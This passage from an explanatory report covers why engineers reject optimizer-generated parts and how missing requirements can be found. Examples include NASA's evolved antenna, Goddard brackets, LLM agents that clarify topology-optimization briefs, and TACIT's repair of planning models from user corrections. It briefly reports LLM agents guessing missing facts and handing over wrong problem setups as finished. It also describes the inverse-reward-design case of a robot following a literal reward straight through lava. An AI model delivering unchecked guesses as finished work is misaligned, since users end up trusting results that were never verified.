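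But some of the objections were mistaken. One participant ruled out three asymmetrical drones, believing that symmetry greatly affects hover time. In the eight-drone problem, the winning drone was asymmetrical and hovered for 307 seconds, two seconds less than the longest hover time among the eight.

The experiment therefore shows that appearance changes people's choices, but not how often it misleads them. All the participants also knew that an AI had generated the designs, so the results can't separate dislike of odd shapes from distrust of the software. Xu and colleagues suggest that design tools could show people the numbers before the pictures.

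### The pull of familiar designs

Familiar designs also influence what people invent. In experiments from 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked people to design products such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, and they tended to copy its features even when told not to. Researchers call this design fixation. According to *Idea fixation in design*, Jansson and Smith worked mainly with senior mechanical engineering students, but one experiment involved professional engineers.

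Later results have varied. When Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers copied the example but industrial designers did not. All these studies asked people to invent designs, and someone who would never have thought of a branching bracket may still recognize a good one. But fixation weakens the case for trusting old parts, since designers may copy a flaw even after a warning.

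Engineers can become attached to manufacturing processes too. *The impact of manufacturing fixation in design* (Brennan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with nine engineers and engineering managers who had worked at a total of 17 companies. The interviewees said designers often choose the process they know best without considering others, and several had seen this limit the use of advanced manufacturing. All nine had encountered the problem, so the interviews can't show how common it is. A familiar process may still be the right choice. McClelland, for example, usually recommends milling, but only after comparing it with printing.

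### Distrust after seeing a mistake

Research on forecasting suggests that an engineer who has seen an optimizer produce even one disconnected part may distrust its later designs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

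This aversion isn't universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes mixed results from earlier research and reports that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the three researchers who had identified the aversion, reports that it can be reduced, because people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

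If engineers behave in the same way, some of their hand edits may make a part more acceptable to them without improving it. A thickened strut would then be poor evidence that the original was too thin. New tools may give engineers more of this control. *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) describes an MIT system that shows an engineer regions of a structure while the algorithm is still generating it, and asks for feedback.

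The comparison with forecasting is limited, though, because a bracket with a higher score is better only if the score covers what people need. In forecasting, everyone agrees that the goal is accuracy, so an algorithm with smaller errors is better.

### An antenna that no expert would have drawn

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three small satellites into orbit in 2006, each with an antenna made of a single, oddly kinked wire. A genetic algorithm had designed the shape. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who developed the antenna, wrote that expert designers would probably not have produced it.

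The algorithm built each candidate from instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", then simulated its performance. In the first version, it tried to minimize

F = VSWR × gain error × gain outliers

VSWR (voltage standing wave ratio) measures how badly the antenna is matched to its radio, and a poor match reflects power back to the radio. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction. The other two factors penalized an antenna for missing its target gain and for having many directions where gain fell below the permitted minimum. The computer took about 10 hours to produce the initial design, according to SpaceNews.

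That design had four identical arms and met its requirements. But while it was in flight tests, the mission switched to a much lower orbit, and the satellites also needed coverage in directions close to the antenna's axis. Because of its symmetry, the four-armed antenna sent no signal straight along that axis, so the team rejected it. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough. Because the satellites would spin, they replaced the outlier penalty with one for uneven gain. Within a month they had a new design and a prototype.

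A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team tested pairs on a model of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, a mixed pair 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. Tests in a radio chamber at Goddard confirmed that the evolved antenna met the requirements.

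Anyone who had refused the wire antenna because of its looks would have been wrong. The team rejected other designs, but for reasons they could state and add to the next search. An antenna is also an easier case than a bracket, because most of what people want from it is a radio signal they can measure in a chamber.

### Evolved structures at Goddard

McClelland uses Fusion 360 to design parts he calls "evolved structures". In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2022), he compares the software with human engineers at designing a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that flies under a balloon. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly, survive the shock of the parachute opening, and have a lowest natural frequency above 100 hertz. Its target mass was 0.2 kilograms.

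A design engineer and a stress analyst worked on the part for two days. Their first version was too heavy, so they cut pockets into it and then adjusted the pockets. Their fourth version met the requirements but was not easy to manufacture. With the software, one engineer entered the requirements in about 30 minutes, and the computer ran for about an hour.

| | Third human version | Software, milled | Software, printed |
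|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency per kilogram (Hz/kg) | 240 | 740 | 885 |
| Peak stress compared with the human design | – | 7 times lower | 9 times lower |

Three of the finished brackets vibrated at frequencies within 3% of the predictions. In load tests, the parts were much stronger than predicted, generally failing at loads more than 200% higher. The milled bracket was also stronger than the printed ones, although the calculations had predicted the opposite. McClelland suggests that the data for the printed metals may have been less accurate.

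This is one comparison by the person who developed the process, and a different pair of engineers might have done better. But the tests are good evidence that such a bracket isn't necessarily weak just because it looks strange.

Many colleagues had that reaction. On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), McClelland said that some people thought the shapes were "weird and scary looking" and immediately saw risk. Project managers, scientists and junior engineers tended to be interested, while the people responsible for delivering the hardware were often warier. Engineers who knew the most about milling had the most misconceptions about it, because their knowledge was out of date and they underestimated what modern five-axis machines can cut.

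In 2022 McClelland said that the Dragonfly mission to Saturn's moon Titan was already using the process. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) described such parts as planned for Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return, but not widely known outside Goddard. DEVELOP3D's *Text to spaceship* reports that another of his projects saved 3 kilograms.

EXCITE made a test flight in August 2024. The balloon reached 130,000 feet, and the flight ended safely after just over ten hours (NASA, 2024). *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)* (Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team was preparing for a longer flight over Antarctica as of June 2026. Even if the evolved bracket was on board in 2024, one safe flight is weaker evidence of its strength than the load tests are.

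McClelland wants engineers to review what the software produces before accepting it. In his Goddard guide, he calls for feedback from the person who will program the machine and be responsible for the finished part, because automated feedback isn't enough for 3D printing or five-axis milling. He recommends using cheap plastic models or virtual reality to check that people can assemble the components. Specialists must also verify flight parts more thoroughly than prototypes, including how they respond to vibration.

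In the guide, McClelland even advises engineers to adjust the mass target until the design "looks good", based on their engineering judgement. An experienced engineer's visual judgement can therefore be useful, but someone still has to check whether it is correct for a particular part.

### Telling a missing requirement from a prejudice

These cases suggest four ways to examine an objection. None is conclusive, and nobody appears to have tried them together on rejected parts.

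**Can the engineer state the objection as a check?** If an engineer objects that a wrench won't fit over a bolt, anyone can measure whether that's true. The belief that asymmetrical drones hover badly could also be measured, and the figures contradicted it. An objection that nobody can put into words may still rest on tacit knowledge rather than prejudice. A company could test that by asking the expert to predict which of several brackets will fail, and then loading them until they do.

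**Do reviewers also reject the part if they don't know who designed it?** Researchers have run this test on code written by people and by AI, but it is harder to run on brackets because optimized ones are easy to recognize. A company could instead tell half the reviewers that a colleague drew the part and the other half that software did. If only the second group rejects it, they are objecting to the software. If both groups reject it, they may have found a fault, or they may all dislike the shape. In the drone study, nearly 90% of people who saw only pictures of two drones chose the same one, so agreement alone is weak evidence of a fault.

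**Would the same reviewers accept a comparable human design?** A reviewer who demands a fatigue test for an optimized bracket, but not for a conventional one with the same stresses, needs a reason for the difference. A good reason might be that conventional brackets of that type have flown for decades, while the new shape has no service history. But it would be inconsistent to accept the human EXCITE bracket and reject the milled one as too weak, because the human design had seven times the peak stress.

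A physical test is the best evidence of whether an engineer's objection is right, if the test reproduces the condition the engineer is worried about. Pulling on a bracket shows whether it will break under that pull, but not whether a mechanic can reach the bolts.

### "It looks too thin"

Suppose a reviewer says this about a round aluminium strut 4 millimetres in diameter and 60 millimetres long. Its ends are hinged, and in use it carries a compression of 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kilograms. The alloy has a stiffness of 69,000 megapascals and begins to deform permanently at a stress of 276 megapascals. The remark could mean several things.

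| What "too thin" could mean | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The metal will yield | Divide the load by the cross-section | Yields at about 12 times the service load |
| The strut will buckle | Use the column formula π²EI/L² | Buckles at about 8 times the service load |
| Someone will bend it by accident | Calculate the effect of a sideways push at the middle | Bends permanently at about 116 newtons |
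| A crack will go unnoticed | Compare the strut with the smallest crack inspectors can reliably find | A 2-millimetre crack would cut halfway through |
| It will flex during machining | Ask the machinist or cut a trial part | Unknown until someone tries |

The reviewer would be wrong about the service load, even if a real strut buckles somewhat below the calculated load. But a sideways push equal to the weight of 12 kilograms would ruin the strut, and someone careless could push that hard by hand. If mechanics work near the bracket, the reviewer has found a missing requirement. If the strut sits inside a closed instrument, the main danger is during assembly, and a temporary cover may be enough.

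Stating the objection this way also shows how much weight it would add to satisfy it. To survive a push of 500 newtons, the strut would have to be about 6.5 millimetres thick and would weigh 2.7 times as much. A general instruction to "make it thicker" could add that weight to every strut, including those nobody can touch.

The concern about machining is realistic too. McClelland's guide shows a part with four separate bolt supports that was stiffer for its weight than a version with the supports joined, but the areas around its bolts bent while the machinist was cutting them.

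The reviewers could also ask whether they would make the same remark about a part designed by people. Steel bicycle spokes are only about 2 millimetres thick, but few engineers would call them too thin, because they know how a wheel loads them and have seen millions of them work. When a thin structure has no such history, engineers can test it under load. NASA (2026) ran a series of tests on a long, thin, lightweight wing to find its structural limits.

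### Signing for a part that nobody can explain

An engineer may have good reason to refuse a sound part. Engineers who approve a design can generally be held to the standard of a reasonably careful professional, and under codes of conduct they shouldn't sign off work they aren't competent to judge. The details vary by country and industry, and many engineers who design products for manufacturers don't need a personal licence, but in all these settings an engineer's signature is supposed to mean that they have adequate grounds for believing the part is safe. An engineer who lacks those grounds should refuse, and the refusal is still right if the part later turns out to be strong.

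But an engineer needs to explain the part, which is easier than explaining the software. Engineers can calculate the force in a strut, inspect it and test it without knowing why the algorithm put it there. McClelland argues that existing methods of analysis, inspection and testing work on these shapes as they do on others. The antenna's developers likewise relied on measurements of the signal, not on a reason for each bend in the wire.

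Responsibility can also make engineers too cautious. Whoever approves an unusual bracket will be blamed if it breaks, while the whole mission benefits if it saves 3 kilograms. McClelland said on the podcast that people who design structures are often cautious because they don't want theirs to be the part that fails. By his figures, the James Webb Space Telescope cost about $1.7 million per kilogram. That is an average for the whole telescope, so removing a kilogram would not have saved that much, but extra weight in a spacecraft is clearly expensive.

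When an engineer refuses a design for lack of evidence, it is reasonable to ask what evidence would be enough. A fatigue test or an independent stress analysis may cost far less than a redesign. If the engineer would still refuse after seeing good results, lack of evidence was probably not the real objection.

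## Can missing requirements be found before a design is accepted?

By the time an engineer rejects a bracket because no wrench fits, somebody has usually analysed the shape, rebuilt it as a CAD model and perhaps made a prototype. Learning about the wrench earlier would save some of that work. To find such requirements sooner, engineers can ask people questions about the brief, show them several different designs, or let them steer the optimizer while it runs.

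Commercial software mostly leaves users to notice missing requirements themselves. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) watched seven people use Fusion 360's generative design feature for the first time, to design a bracket for a ship's engine. Only one, a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics, submitted a part that met both the strength and the shape requirements. The other six included two mechanical engineers with more than 30 years in industry.

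The engineers were familiar with the task, but they often didn't know the software's assumptions. When they applied a load to several bolt holes, for example, the program put the full load on each hole instead of dividing it among them. One designer didn't recognize the settings for the milling tool, kept the defaults and said, "I just hit okay on that." Another doubted that a bolt would fit, but accepted the shape because the software had produced it.

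In a second study, experienced users helped newcomers over a video link. After a run, they often asked, "Is that what you wanted?" One told a designer to lengthen an obstacle so that a bolt could always get in, and said afterwards that the software could have saved time by asking at the start whether a bolt would fit.

### Asking only when the answer matters

Many open details barely affect the design, so a program that asked about all of them would waste people's time. Yang and Wang's procedure, consequence-guided clarification, calculates whether an answer matters before asking for it.

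1. A person lists the details that the brief leaves open and the plausible values of each. Every complete combination of values is a "reading" of the brief.
2. The program optimizes a design for each reading, from two different starting points, and records the lowest compliance it finds.
3. It tests every design under every reading that is still open.
4. If one design has a compliance within 5% of the best under all the open readings, the program accepts it and asks nothing more.
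5. Otherwise it asks a question, crosses out the readings that disagree with the answer, and returns to step 4. If no design passes after three questions, it accepts none.

The loss ℓ(d, t) is the fraction by which design d's compliance under reading t exceeds the lowest compliance found for that reading.

To choose a question, the program works out what would happen after each possible answer. It finds the design that would do best under the remaining readings and notes that design's largest loss. The score of question q is the worst of these results:

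score(q) = max over answers [ min over designs d ( max over remaining readings t of ℓ(d, t) ) ]

The program asks the question with the lowest score.

One of Yang and Wang's test problems leaves open both the height and the width of a load, which gives six readings. The best available design had a loss of 671% under at least one of them. Asking about the width could leave the loss that high, but after a question about the height it would be at most 0.06%, whatever the answer. The program therefore asks about the height and then accepts a design without ever finding out the width. (This example uses a faster version of the procedure, which at first optimizes designs for only some of the readings.)

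Yang and Wang tested the procedure on their 36 published problems. They treated each of 134 readings as the one the author had meant and simulated correct answers to the questions. The procedure took 105 questions, compared with 188 for asking about every open detail. Both totals exclude questions about the direction or sign of a load and the amount of material, which the program always asks.

Most of the reduction in questions comes from the 5% test. Yang and Wang needed 117 questions when they applied the test only to the design for the most obvious reading and updated that design after each answer. Choosing questions by their worst answer saved no questions compared with a fixed order, though only 11 of the problems had more than one detail to choose between. The order did matter when they used longer lists of readings.

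However, the test needs the calculations. A simpler rule used only the type of detail to determine whether to ask a question, without optimizing for the other readings. It led to 143 questions, and in 15 of the 134 cases the accepted design still failed under a reading that remained open.

With the faster version, avoiding each question required nearly three minutes of extra optimization for two-dimensional problems and about 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. Yang and Wang acknowledge that asking every question is better when answers are easy to get and immediate. The procedure could be more useful when a question has to go to a specialist or a supplier who takes days to reply, but they did not test it with real people.

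### Requirements missing from the list

The procedure covers only the readings someone has listed. Suppose the list for the pump bracket includes three possible pump positions but no requirement to leave room for a wrench. A design could pass under all three readings even if a strut kept a wrench from reaching the bolts. The engineer could add a reading that keeps the space around the bolts empty, but only after thinking of the wrench.

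The list also depends on who writes it. Yang and Wang independently judged whether their sources had left each of 69 details open, not counting the details they always ask about. One considered all 69 open, and the other only 44. They had the published descriptions and were looking for gaps, so an engineer in a hurry would probably miss more.

The test can also make a listed detail look harmless, because it measures only compliance. Reversing a single load doesn't change a part's compliance, so the calculated loss is zero. But the reversal can turn tension in a slender strut into compression, and the strut may buckle. Yang and Wang avoid this mistake by always asking for the sign of the load. The same problem could arise with any detail that affects fatigue, cost or repair but not stiffness.

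### Can a language model think of the questions?

A language model could help by suggesting gaps that the author of the brief hasn't noticed. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in operations research, which covers problems such as planning deliveries and factory production. They removed a total of 178 goals and rules from 100 complete problem descriptions. One missing rule might be whether a courier has to return to the starting point. A simulated customer knew the missing facts but revealed them only when asked.

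The InterOPT method keeps a running list of possible gaps in six categories, including objectives, time limits and whether a rule is strict or flexible. At each turn, the model drafts three questions about gaps it hasn't asked about yet and selects one. With multiple-choice questions, it found all the important missing requirements in 67.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for the same model without the list. But it needed about 10 questions per run instead of 2.4.

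InterOPT did less well with open-ended questions. It uncovered everything important in 53.8% of runs, compared with 58.3% for the best competing method. Its main fault was stopping too early. In 40.6% of runs, it went ahead while an important rule was still unknown. Fusion 360 similarly produces a bracket even if no one has reserved space for the bolts.

These results show that a model can find requirements without a ready-made list. But every missing requirement in the test came from a complete written description, so somebody had already put it into words. Requirements that a machinist has never explained are probably harder to find.

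In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested language-model agents on topology optimization. They wrote 50 briefs, of which 40 were complete, seven needed clarification and three described impossible problems. The agents had to turn each brief into a precise set of loads, supports and regions, or refuse.

| Agent | Correct out of 50 | Wrong problems delivered as finished | Questions asked |
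|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol, not allowed to ask | 44 | 6 | – |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, allowed to ask | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, allowed to ask | 46 | 4 | 7 |

The agent made six errors when it asked no questions. In five, it guessed a missing fact, and in the other, it added solid supports that the brief hadn't requested. One incorrect problem setup led to a design with 164% more compliance than the intended design, and another left almost nothing to carry the intended load.

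Asking questions removed these errors, but 45 of the 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete. The answers also came from a program that had the correct facts and gave them even when none of the agent's suggested options was right. A real engineer might not know the answer, or might stop reading carefully after many unnecessary questions. Claude asked far fewer questions but guessed a load in two cases. Its other two errors were mistakes with units, which a question about missing facts would not have caught.

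Automatic checks are a poor substitute for asking questions. Yang and Wang altered correct problem descriptions so that they no longer matched what the problem's author wanted, and their 13 formal rules caught only 21 of 226 such changes. The rules can detect a part that is free to spin because it has too few supports. But a problem with a load in the wrong place is usually still valid, so the rules don't detect the error.

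In *TO-Master*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that draws the loads and supports and starts the optimization only after the user confirms the drawing. They demonstrated it on 11 problems, including a jet-engine bracket with its bolt holes preserved. A misplaced load is easy to spot in a drawing, but the people who accepted Fusion 360's defaults might have clicked past this step too.

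*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) describes a system in which LLM agents do much of the checking. One agent translates the user's request into a mathematical problem, and another validates it. A third, the "Critic", compares the finished shape with the request, looks for faults such as checkerboard patterns, and sends instructions for another attempt if it finds a problem. This can save an engineer from having to diagnose a bad run, but the Critic has no reason to check that a wrench will fit if the request doesn't mention one.

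### Showing people designs that differ

Questions work less well for finding requirements that people recognize only when a design violates them. The designer in the train experiment objected to dumping waste on the track only after considering a bin that would do so. To find such requirements, it may help to show people several designs that are nearly as good as the best one but look very different.

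*Modeling to Generate Alternatives: The HSJ Approach* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) proposed a method for producing alternative designs, called "hop, skip and jump" (HSJ), and illustrated it with land-use planning.

The program finds the best solution in the usual way, then searches for another that avoids whatever the first one used:

minimize Σ xₖ over all k in K

subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f* and all the original limits

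Here f* is the best score for a goal such as mass, where lower is better, and ε is how much worse than f* a score can be before the planner rejects it. K contains every variable that was above zero in the solutions found so far. After each run, the program adds the newly used variables to K and searches again.

Suppose a pump can hang from an upper bar, a lower bar, a side bar or any combination of them. A kilogram of metal provides 100 units of stiffness in the upper bar, 98 in the lower bar and 96 in the side bar. The brief specifies at least 100 units of stiffness at the lowest possible mass, but the engineer will accept up to 5% more mass than the minimum.

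| Run | What the program minimizes | Design | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total mass | Upper bar only | 1.00 kg |
| 2 | Metal in the upper bar | Lower bar only | 1.02 kg |
| 3 | Metal in the upper and lower bars | Side bar only | 1.04 kg |

(Several mixtures of the lower and side bars would also satisfy the second run. The table shows one possible result.)

If the upper bar blocks the wall bolts, a mechanic can point this out as soon as the engineer shows the three drawings. The second design avoids the problem and weighs only 20 grams more. Neither person had to think of the wrench in advance. If the engineer had drawn only slight variations of the first design, every version would have kept most of its metal in the upper bar and blocked the bolts.

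An engineer could adapt this to SIMP by minimizing the overlap with the solid elements of earlier designs, while keeping compliance within 5% of the best. But overlap is an imperfect measure of difference, because a strut that moves sideways by its own width no longer overlaps with its old position, though a mechanic would hardly call the design new. The result also depends on the allowance: if leaving room for a wrench adds 8% to the mass, a search limited to 5% will not find that design.

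Other methods can produce varied alternatives. Chang, Brill and Hopkins used a wastewater treatment problem to illustrate three, including a random search and a method that screens combinations of options. More recently, researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to generate trusses with similar performance, so designers can choose among them by appearance.

### Design by shopping

In 1999, the engineer Richard Balling named a related approach "design by shopping". Car buyers may start with only a rough idea of what they want, then discover by comparing cars that the height of the boot matters more to them than the engine. In design by shopping, a computer generates a large set of designs and plots them by measures such as mass and stiffness. The user narrows the range, looks at individual designs and changes their mind as they go. They don't have to state how much extra weight they would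 accept for easier repair until they can see what the trade involves.

General Motors' engineers did something similar when they chose from more than 150 seat-belt brackets. The approach works well for preferences that people form by looking, such as whether a part seems robust, but less well for properties that don't show in a picture or plot.

A shopping tool that displays only noninferior designs can also hide a design the user would prefer. In the pump example, it would show only the upper bar, because the lower bar is heavier and no stiffer.

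The usual objection is that people can't cope with so many options. Novakovic chose clay for this reason, and people in the drone experiment picked the highest-scoring design less often as the number of options grew.

The objection is a good one against showing every design, but weaker against showing three or four carefully chosen ones. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) presents experimental evidence that people working with a computer model make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones. The evidence concerns complex planning problems rather than machine parts, but it suggests that the variety of the designs, which HSJ aims for, matters more than their number.

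Who reviews the designs also matters. A stress analyst may examine all three ways of hanging the pump without noticing the bolts. The engineer would learn more from ten minutes with a mechanic and a machinist than from generating another hundred designs.

### Steering the optimizer while it runs

Some engineers would rather correct a design as it takes shape than choose from finished ones. Surveys summarized in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (2026) found that practitioners were generally willing to use automated design tools. The obstacles were lack of time, the effort of learning the tools, and the feeling that the software was "too black-box".

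*Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (Ha and Carstensen, 2023) presents HiTop, a method that lets the user intervene during optimization. It starts with ordinary compliance minimization. Once a structure has begun to appear, the program pauses for the user to judge it. The user can mark a region and change the minimum width of the members there, and the program continues with the new limit.

In an example described by MIT, where HiTop was developed, the user marked a strut, and the program removed it and strengthened some of the others to compensate. Manufacturing limits on width also force thin struts to grow or disappear, but they apply to the whole part. HiTop lets the user apply the limit only where something looks wrong.

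According to MIT, the change led to a better final design, though a fully rigorous and much slower algorithm might do better. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes a later version, HiTop 2.0, which lets users set minimum and maximum sizes for both solid members and empty spaces. HiTop's developers used these controls on test parts to improve stress, energy absorption and the eigenvalues that govern vibration and buckling.

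Engineers already know about these requirements but often leave them out because the calculations are slow or difficult. With HiTop, the engineer can use judgement to improve the shape with little computation, then run one detailed analysis to check whether the change worked. This check is important because a thicker strut may look safer without being safer. Comparing the compliance before and after the change would also show how much stiffness was lost.

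Engineers could also use control over empty spaces to express some practical requirements. An engineer who sees struts crowding around a bolt could set a larger minimum gap there, which is close to requiring room for a wrench. But width limits can't specify that a surface must be flat enough for a heater or that a part must be cheap to inspect.

*TO-Agents* lists other ways for users to state their preferences, including sketches, virtual reality, and holes or patterns that the final shape must contain. Some methods give extra weight to the sensitivities of chosen elements, so the optimizer is more likely to keep material there.

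Faster computers make this kind of exchange more practical. In the software Yang and Wang built for their agent tests, a user who changed the brief got a rough new design within 2.4 seconds in at least 95% of trials on every problem. At that speed, an engineer can test a doubt about the bracket while talking to the mechanic who will service it.

### Which requirements can each method reach?

Nobody appears to have compared questions, alternative designs and steering on the same parts, but their likely strengths can be inferred from why requirements go missing.

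| Why the requirement is missing | Asking | Showing different designs | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seemed too obvious | Works if a person or a model thinks of the question | Works if one of the designs visibly violates it | Works if the user notices the violation |
| Someone else knows it | Works if the question reaches that person | Works if that person sees the designs | Often fails, because only the engineer is at the screen |
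| People recognize it only in a design that violates it | Usually fails before a design exists | Probably the best of the three | Works, but for one design at a time |
| Nobody can measure it | Records the wish without giving the optimizer a score | Lets people choose by eye | Lets people adjust by eye, within the available controls |
| People disagree about it | Can reveal the disagreement | Shows what each preference would cost | Lets whoever is at the controls decide |

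Of the three methods, only asking questions can easily uncover requirements that have no visible form. Asking the people responsible for certification might have revealed that the Airbus partition's alloy was not yet qualified for flight, which no drawing would have shown. Looking at designs works better for access, appearance and assembly, where people may not know what they want until they see it.

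An engineer designing the pump bracket could therefore start by asking the mechanic which tools have to reach the wall, then show the mechanic two or three different layouts and adjust the chosen one by hand. The engineer would then probably remember the wrench and the cable clip, but could still miss a cleaning fluid that slowly corrodes the metal if the mechanic has never connected the fluid with the cracks in the old brackets.

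## Can a system learn missing requirements from refusals?

Some requirements will surface only when somebody objects to a design, however carefully an engineer questions people beforehand. When a person overrides the software by replacing or correcting what it proposed, the override is evidence about what the brief left out. A program could use this evidence to repair the brief, but a single override usually has several possible explanations.

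Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, illustrate the difficulty with a factory that makes x motors and y machines. The planning software has to

maximize 2x + 5y

subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, where x and y are whole numbers

The two limits represent production capacity and handling. The best plan is (0, 3), no motors and three machines, which scores 15. But every machine needs a motor, and the model doesn't include that rule, so the user changes the plan to (2, 2), which scores 14.

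If the user had only refused (0, 3), the software would have learned only that this plan is unacceptable. The correction to (2, 2) also supplies a good plan, but it doesn't reveal the missing rule. The true rule, x ≥ y, makes (2, 2) the best plan, but so does a limit of two machines. So does a different goal in which a motor is worth 3 instead of 2, because (2, 2) then scores 16 and (0, 3) still scores 15. If both capacities are doubled, to 20 and 8, these three explanations give different best plans.

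| Explanation | Best plan at first | Best plan with doubled capacities |
|---|---|---|
| The original model was right | (0, 3) | (1, 6) |
| Each machine needs a motor: x ≥ y | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| The factory can make at most two machines: y ≤ 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| A motor is worth 3, not 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 6) |

If the user corrects the larger plan to (4, 4), the motor rule is the only one in the table that fits both corrections. But the goal 3x + 4y, which isn't in the table, also fits. It would give a wrong answer only in some third case. For example, if only the first capacity rose, from 10 to 12, it would lead to four machines and no motors. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, because more than one explanation fits the data.

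The pump bracket raises the same problem. An engineer might refuse it because a strut blocks the wall bolts, but the refusal alone would be equally consistent with the engineer disliking thin struts or worrying about cost.

### How TACIT repairs a model

TACIT, developed at MIT and Microsoft Research, starts with a flawed planning model and a set of past cases, each containing the model's plan and the plan the user chose. It searches for changes to the model that explain as many cases as possible. A changed model explains a case if it ranks the user's plan best or nearly best, and clearly above the plan the user replaced.

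For some of these changes, an optimizer first searches for a "cut", an inequality that holds for all the users' plans and fails for as many of the model's own plans as possible. It favours cuts with few terms. A language model then tidies the cut and tries to generalize it. In one test, the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 could never work on the same day. The optimizer's cut kept them apart only on day 7, and the language model extended it to every day.

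Other changes start with the language model. It reads the planning model and some of the corrections, then proposes a rule with the numbers left blank. In a transport problem, it suggested that goods travel in batches of a fixed size, and the optimizer calculated from the data that the size was two. Unlike a cut, such a rule can add a new quantity to the planning model, here the number of batches. TACIT also readjusts the weights in the goal, and it keeps a change only if the new model explains more cases.

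Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 scenarios, each with 128 past cases. They counted a scenario as repaired if at least one of five runs produced a planning model that gave acceptable, near-optimal plans in all 256 new cases. TACIT repaired 30 scenarios (78.9%). The best baseline, in which the same language model rewrote the planning model without the optimizer's help, repaired 23 (60.5%). Single runs succeeded on average 64.2% of the time with TACIT and 46.8% with the baseline, and these rates are a better guide to what a user could expect.

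Combining the two methods helped. With a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cuts alone succeeded in 14.7% of runs, and rules from the language model with guessed numbers succeeded in 21.1%. Calculating those numbers from the data raised the rate to 41.1%, and the full system reached 45.3%.

These were planning problems with known answers, such as delivery routes and staff rotas, and none involved a mechanical part. The researchers also simulated the users, producing their corrections by solving the correct model, so the data contained no human habits or prejudices.

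This method would be harder to apply to a bracket. TACIT works on models made of linear formulas, and its language model relies on the meaning of the variables. SIMP is nonlinear, and the density of element 412 doesn't indicate that the element sits in front of a bolt. Someone would first have to describe the bracket in terms such as clearance and wall thickness, and might leave out the quantity that matters.

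### Working backwards from decisions

TACIT builds on inverse optimization. An ordinary optimizer takes a goal and limits and computes a decision, while an inverse one takes a decision and computes a goal or limits that would make it optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review the field. In early work from 1992, Burton and Toint estimated the costs of links in a network on the assumption that known routes were the cheapest. In 2001 Ahuja and Orlin showed that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program, which makes it practical to solve. A common version is

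minimize ‖θ − θ̂‖ subject to x̂ being optimal under θ

Here x̂ is the observed decision, θ̂ is a first guess at the unknown numbers, and θ is the corrected guess. Suppose an analyst applies this to the motors, takes the two limits as correct, and adds up the changes to the two values in the goal. The smallest change that explains the correction is to raise the value of a motor from 2 to 2.5, which makes (2, 2) tie with (0, 3), but this doesn't show the analyst that machines need motors.

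Most of this research infers goals from good decisions. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) infers limits from both accepted and rejected ones. It applies the method to radiotherapy for breast cancer, where a planner proposes a treatment and an oncologist accepts it or sends it back with instructions. Oncologists refuse some plans that meet every written guideline because they think a better one is possible for that patient. Most of the plans they accept break at least one guideline. The method therefore tries to recover the limits oncologists actually apply, which differ from the written ones.

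This is close to what an engineering company would want to do with refused brackets, but two of its assumptions suit that use poorly. It assumes that the expert decides rationally and that the acceptable plans form a convex set, meaning any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. One good bracket may have a strut to the left of a bolt and another may have it to the right, but a blend of the two would have half-dense metal on both sides. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi also warn that a tailored set of limits can make any decision look optimal, so a perfect fit to one decision proves little.

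According to Bouscary and colleagues, newer methods, including one published by Ren and colleagues in 2025, learn the goal and the limits together. But these methods can't easily add new kinds of variables. Another group of methods learns to predict how users change a plan, without looking for the reason. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied this idea to log transport in 2026. Bouscary and colleagues tested two older versions, and neither recovered a correct model. When they made one version follow its predictions more strictly, it broke the hidden limits less often, but its share of near-optimal plans fell from 13% to 1%.

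### A stated goal as evidence

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem with rewards, the scores that AI agents learn to maximize. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, valid only for the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The practice maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the real world also contains lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. Yet every possible penalty for lava, including none, would have led to the same behaviour on the practice maps. The designer's silence therefore reveals nothing about lava. The method expresses this as

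P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w*ᵀφ])

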